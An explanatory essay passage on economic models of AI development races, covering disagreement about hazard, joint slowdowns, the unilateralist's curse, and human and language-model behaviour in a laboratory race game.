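In Bonomi's model, an optimist about a research approach can persuade a skeptic by achieving a breakthrough, and both then have another period in which to act on the news. A skeptic who thinks an approach is dangerous has no equivalent way to persuade an optimist, because the disaster that would support the skeptic's view would also end the race.

Until a disaster happens, the evidence slowly shifts towards the optimist's view. Suppose a firm starts with a 0.9 probability that the hazard is 0.2 per year rather than 0.1. After nine years without a disaster, it should lower that probability to 0.79. Even a disaster would not be conclusive, since at any given moment it is only twice as likely under the higher hazard.

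The skeptic therefore needs warning signs, such as failed safety tests or small accidents. In the stopping example where profit doesn't depend on the rival, an optimist who gives the higher hazard a probability of 0.1 stops at about 8.6. After one warning that is four times as likely under the higher hazard, the optimist stops at about 7.5, and after a second, at about 5.7. This works only if both firms agree beforehand on what counts as a warning, because an optimist might otherwise take a small accident as proof that the safeguards had worked.

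### Slowing down without agreeing

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and there is no danger while the leading firm stays level with it or behind. Firms can race at full speed or pace themselves to match it. A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's. If the hazard is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety research, the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

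(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

Fudenberg and Koh first consider strategies that depend only on the current state of the race. Below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint pacing is not. Between the cutoffs, both are equilibria, so the firms may race even though they would each prefer to pace. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium but unconditional racing is not. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

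This model also assumes that both firms know the hazard, but the argument for the lower cutoff holds even if only one firm thinks the hazard is low. Whatever its rival does, a firm that races forever sets the frontier itself, so it faces the same risk as in a joint race and earns at least as much. An optimist who puts the hazard at 0.4 will therefore refuse to pace, even if the skeptic puts it at 1.2. The skeptic then races as well, because slowing down would reduce its profit without changing the risk.

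Faster safety research could solve this problem without changing anyone's estimate of the hazard. If g rises to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. The optimist still thinks the hazard is 0.4, but now prefers joint pacing to a joint race because pacing sacrifices less growth.

The more optimistic firm's belief matters even more when firms can hide their progress. Suppose a firm can race ahead in secret until it deploys a model, and only then does its rival learn of its progress. With g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, a firm that puts the hazard at 0.9 will keep to a joint slowdown if this lag is at most about seven months, but a firm that puts it at 0.6 will do so only if the lag is at most about a month. The lag must therefore be short enough for the less worried firm to keep to the slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to unreleased models, such as METR,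 could shorten it.

### The unilateralist's curse

In both models, the firm least worried about the danger can determine how much risk everyone faces. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem. Several people who want what is best for the group each estimate the value of an action that any of them could take alone, and their estimates contain independent errors. If each acts on their own estimate, one overly optimistic person can cause a harmful action, and a larger group is more likely to include such a person.

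In the stopping example, suppose the hazard is really 0.2 and each firm has a one in four chance of mistakenly estimating it at 0.1. The chance that at least one firm makes this mistake, and takes the race to 9, is 25% with one firm, 44% with two and 76% with five. Firms that overestimate the hazard don't offset this, because they can't make the others stop.

AI labs fit some of these assumptions better than others. If the danger comes from whichever lab is in front, one lab can act alone. But labs also compete for private gains, which gives them a reason to race even when their estimates are correct. Their errors are also unlikely to be independent, since their researchers read the same papers and often change employers. Five labs that all make the same mistake are little worse than one, so shared errors weaken the effect of having more labs.

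People who differ only in their information can correct for the curse. Someone who finds that nobody else wants to act should suspect that their own estimate is too favourable. If the two firms treated 0.1 and 0.2 as equally good estimates, they could settle on 0.15 and both stop at about 5.7. Under open disagreement this correction fails, because the optimist doesn't treat the skeptic's estimate as evidence. The optimist could still agree to follow a group decision, but it would expect the group's rule to give the wrong answer.

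### Do people respond to the size of the risk?

In the stopping example, halving the believed hazard more than doubles the length of the race. The laboratory experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* gives some reason to doubt that people respond so strongly. It was originally designed to test whether a higher stated risk makes players more careful, and it showed that players took more risks when they were behind.

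The experimenters recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Pairs of players chose between Safe and Unsafe development for at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and paid more in every round. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, but could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

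These differences in risk should have affected players' choices. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Unsafe could each expect about 27 units at a maximum risk of 60% and about 7 at 90%, while two who always chose Safe would each get 59. Yet players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both risk levels. The experimenters had registered this comparison in advance and expected more Safe choices at 90%. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured by their choices among gambles before the race, did not predict their choices in the race either.

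When the maximum risk was 10%, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, which suggests they did not ignore risk altogether. But the experimenters added this group later, and its mix of nationalities was different. South Africans made up 69% of it, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. After the analysis controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

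The rival's last move better predicted whether a player chose Unsafe. In one of the regressions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The experimenters looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, and it may not be causal. If labs behaved the same way, a skeptic might gain more by visibly slowing down than by convincing an optimist that the risk was 90% instead of 60%.

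Both players in the experiment were told the true risk, so the experiment did not create any disagreement about danger. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it. The players therefore had no reason to persuade each other, and their only reason to fear a rival's recklessness was that the rival might win. The results cast doubt on the idea that people respond smoothly to risk, but they can't show how labs would respond to a shared danger when the labs disagree about its size.

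### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices at each maximum risk, with ten races per model at each level.

| Players | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk | Change from 10% to 90% risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% | −7.6 |
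| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% | −46.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% | −30.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% | −21.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% | −1.0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% | +2.2 |

The Gemini models took fewer risks as the stated danger rose, as the race models predict. The two GPT models did not respond consistently. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 responded most strongly, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. GPT-5.4 nano chose Unsafe at nearly the same overall rate as people, but its choices depended much less on its opponent's previous move.

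The wording of the prompt often affected the models' choices more than the stated risk did. Pham and colleagues also described the player's company as led by an executive with one of six attitudes to risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly. But it was right only 22% of the time when it had to update the state of the race after a move, and 17% when it had to calculate an expected payoff. They did not test the larger models, which may do much better. Until someone does, a drop in Unsafe choices at higher risk is only weak evidence that a model has weighed the danger against the prize.
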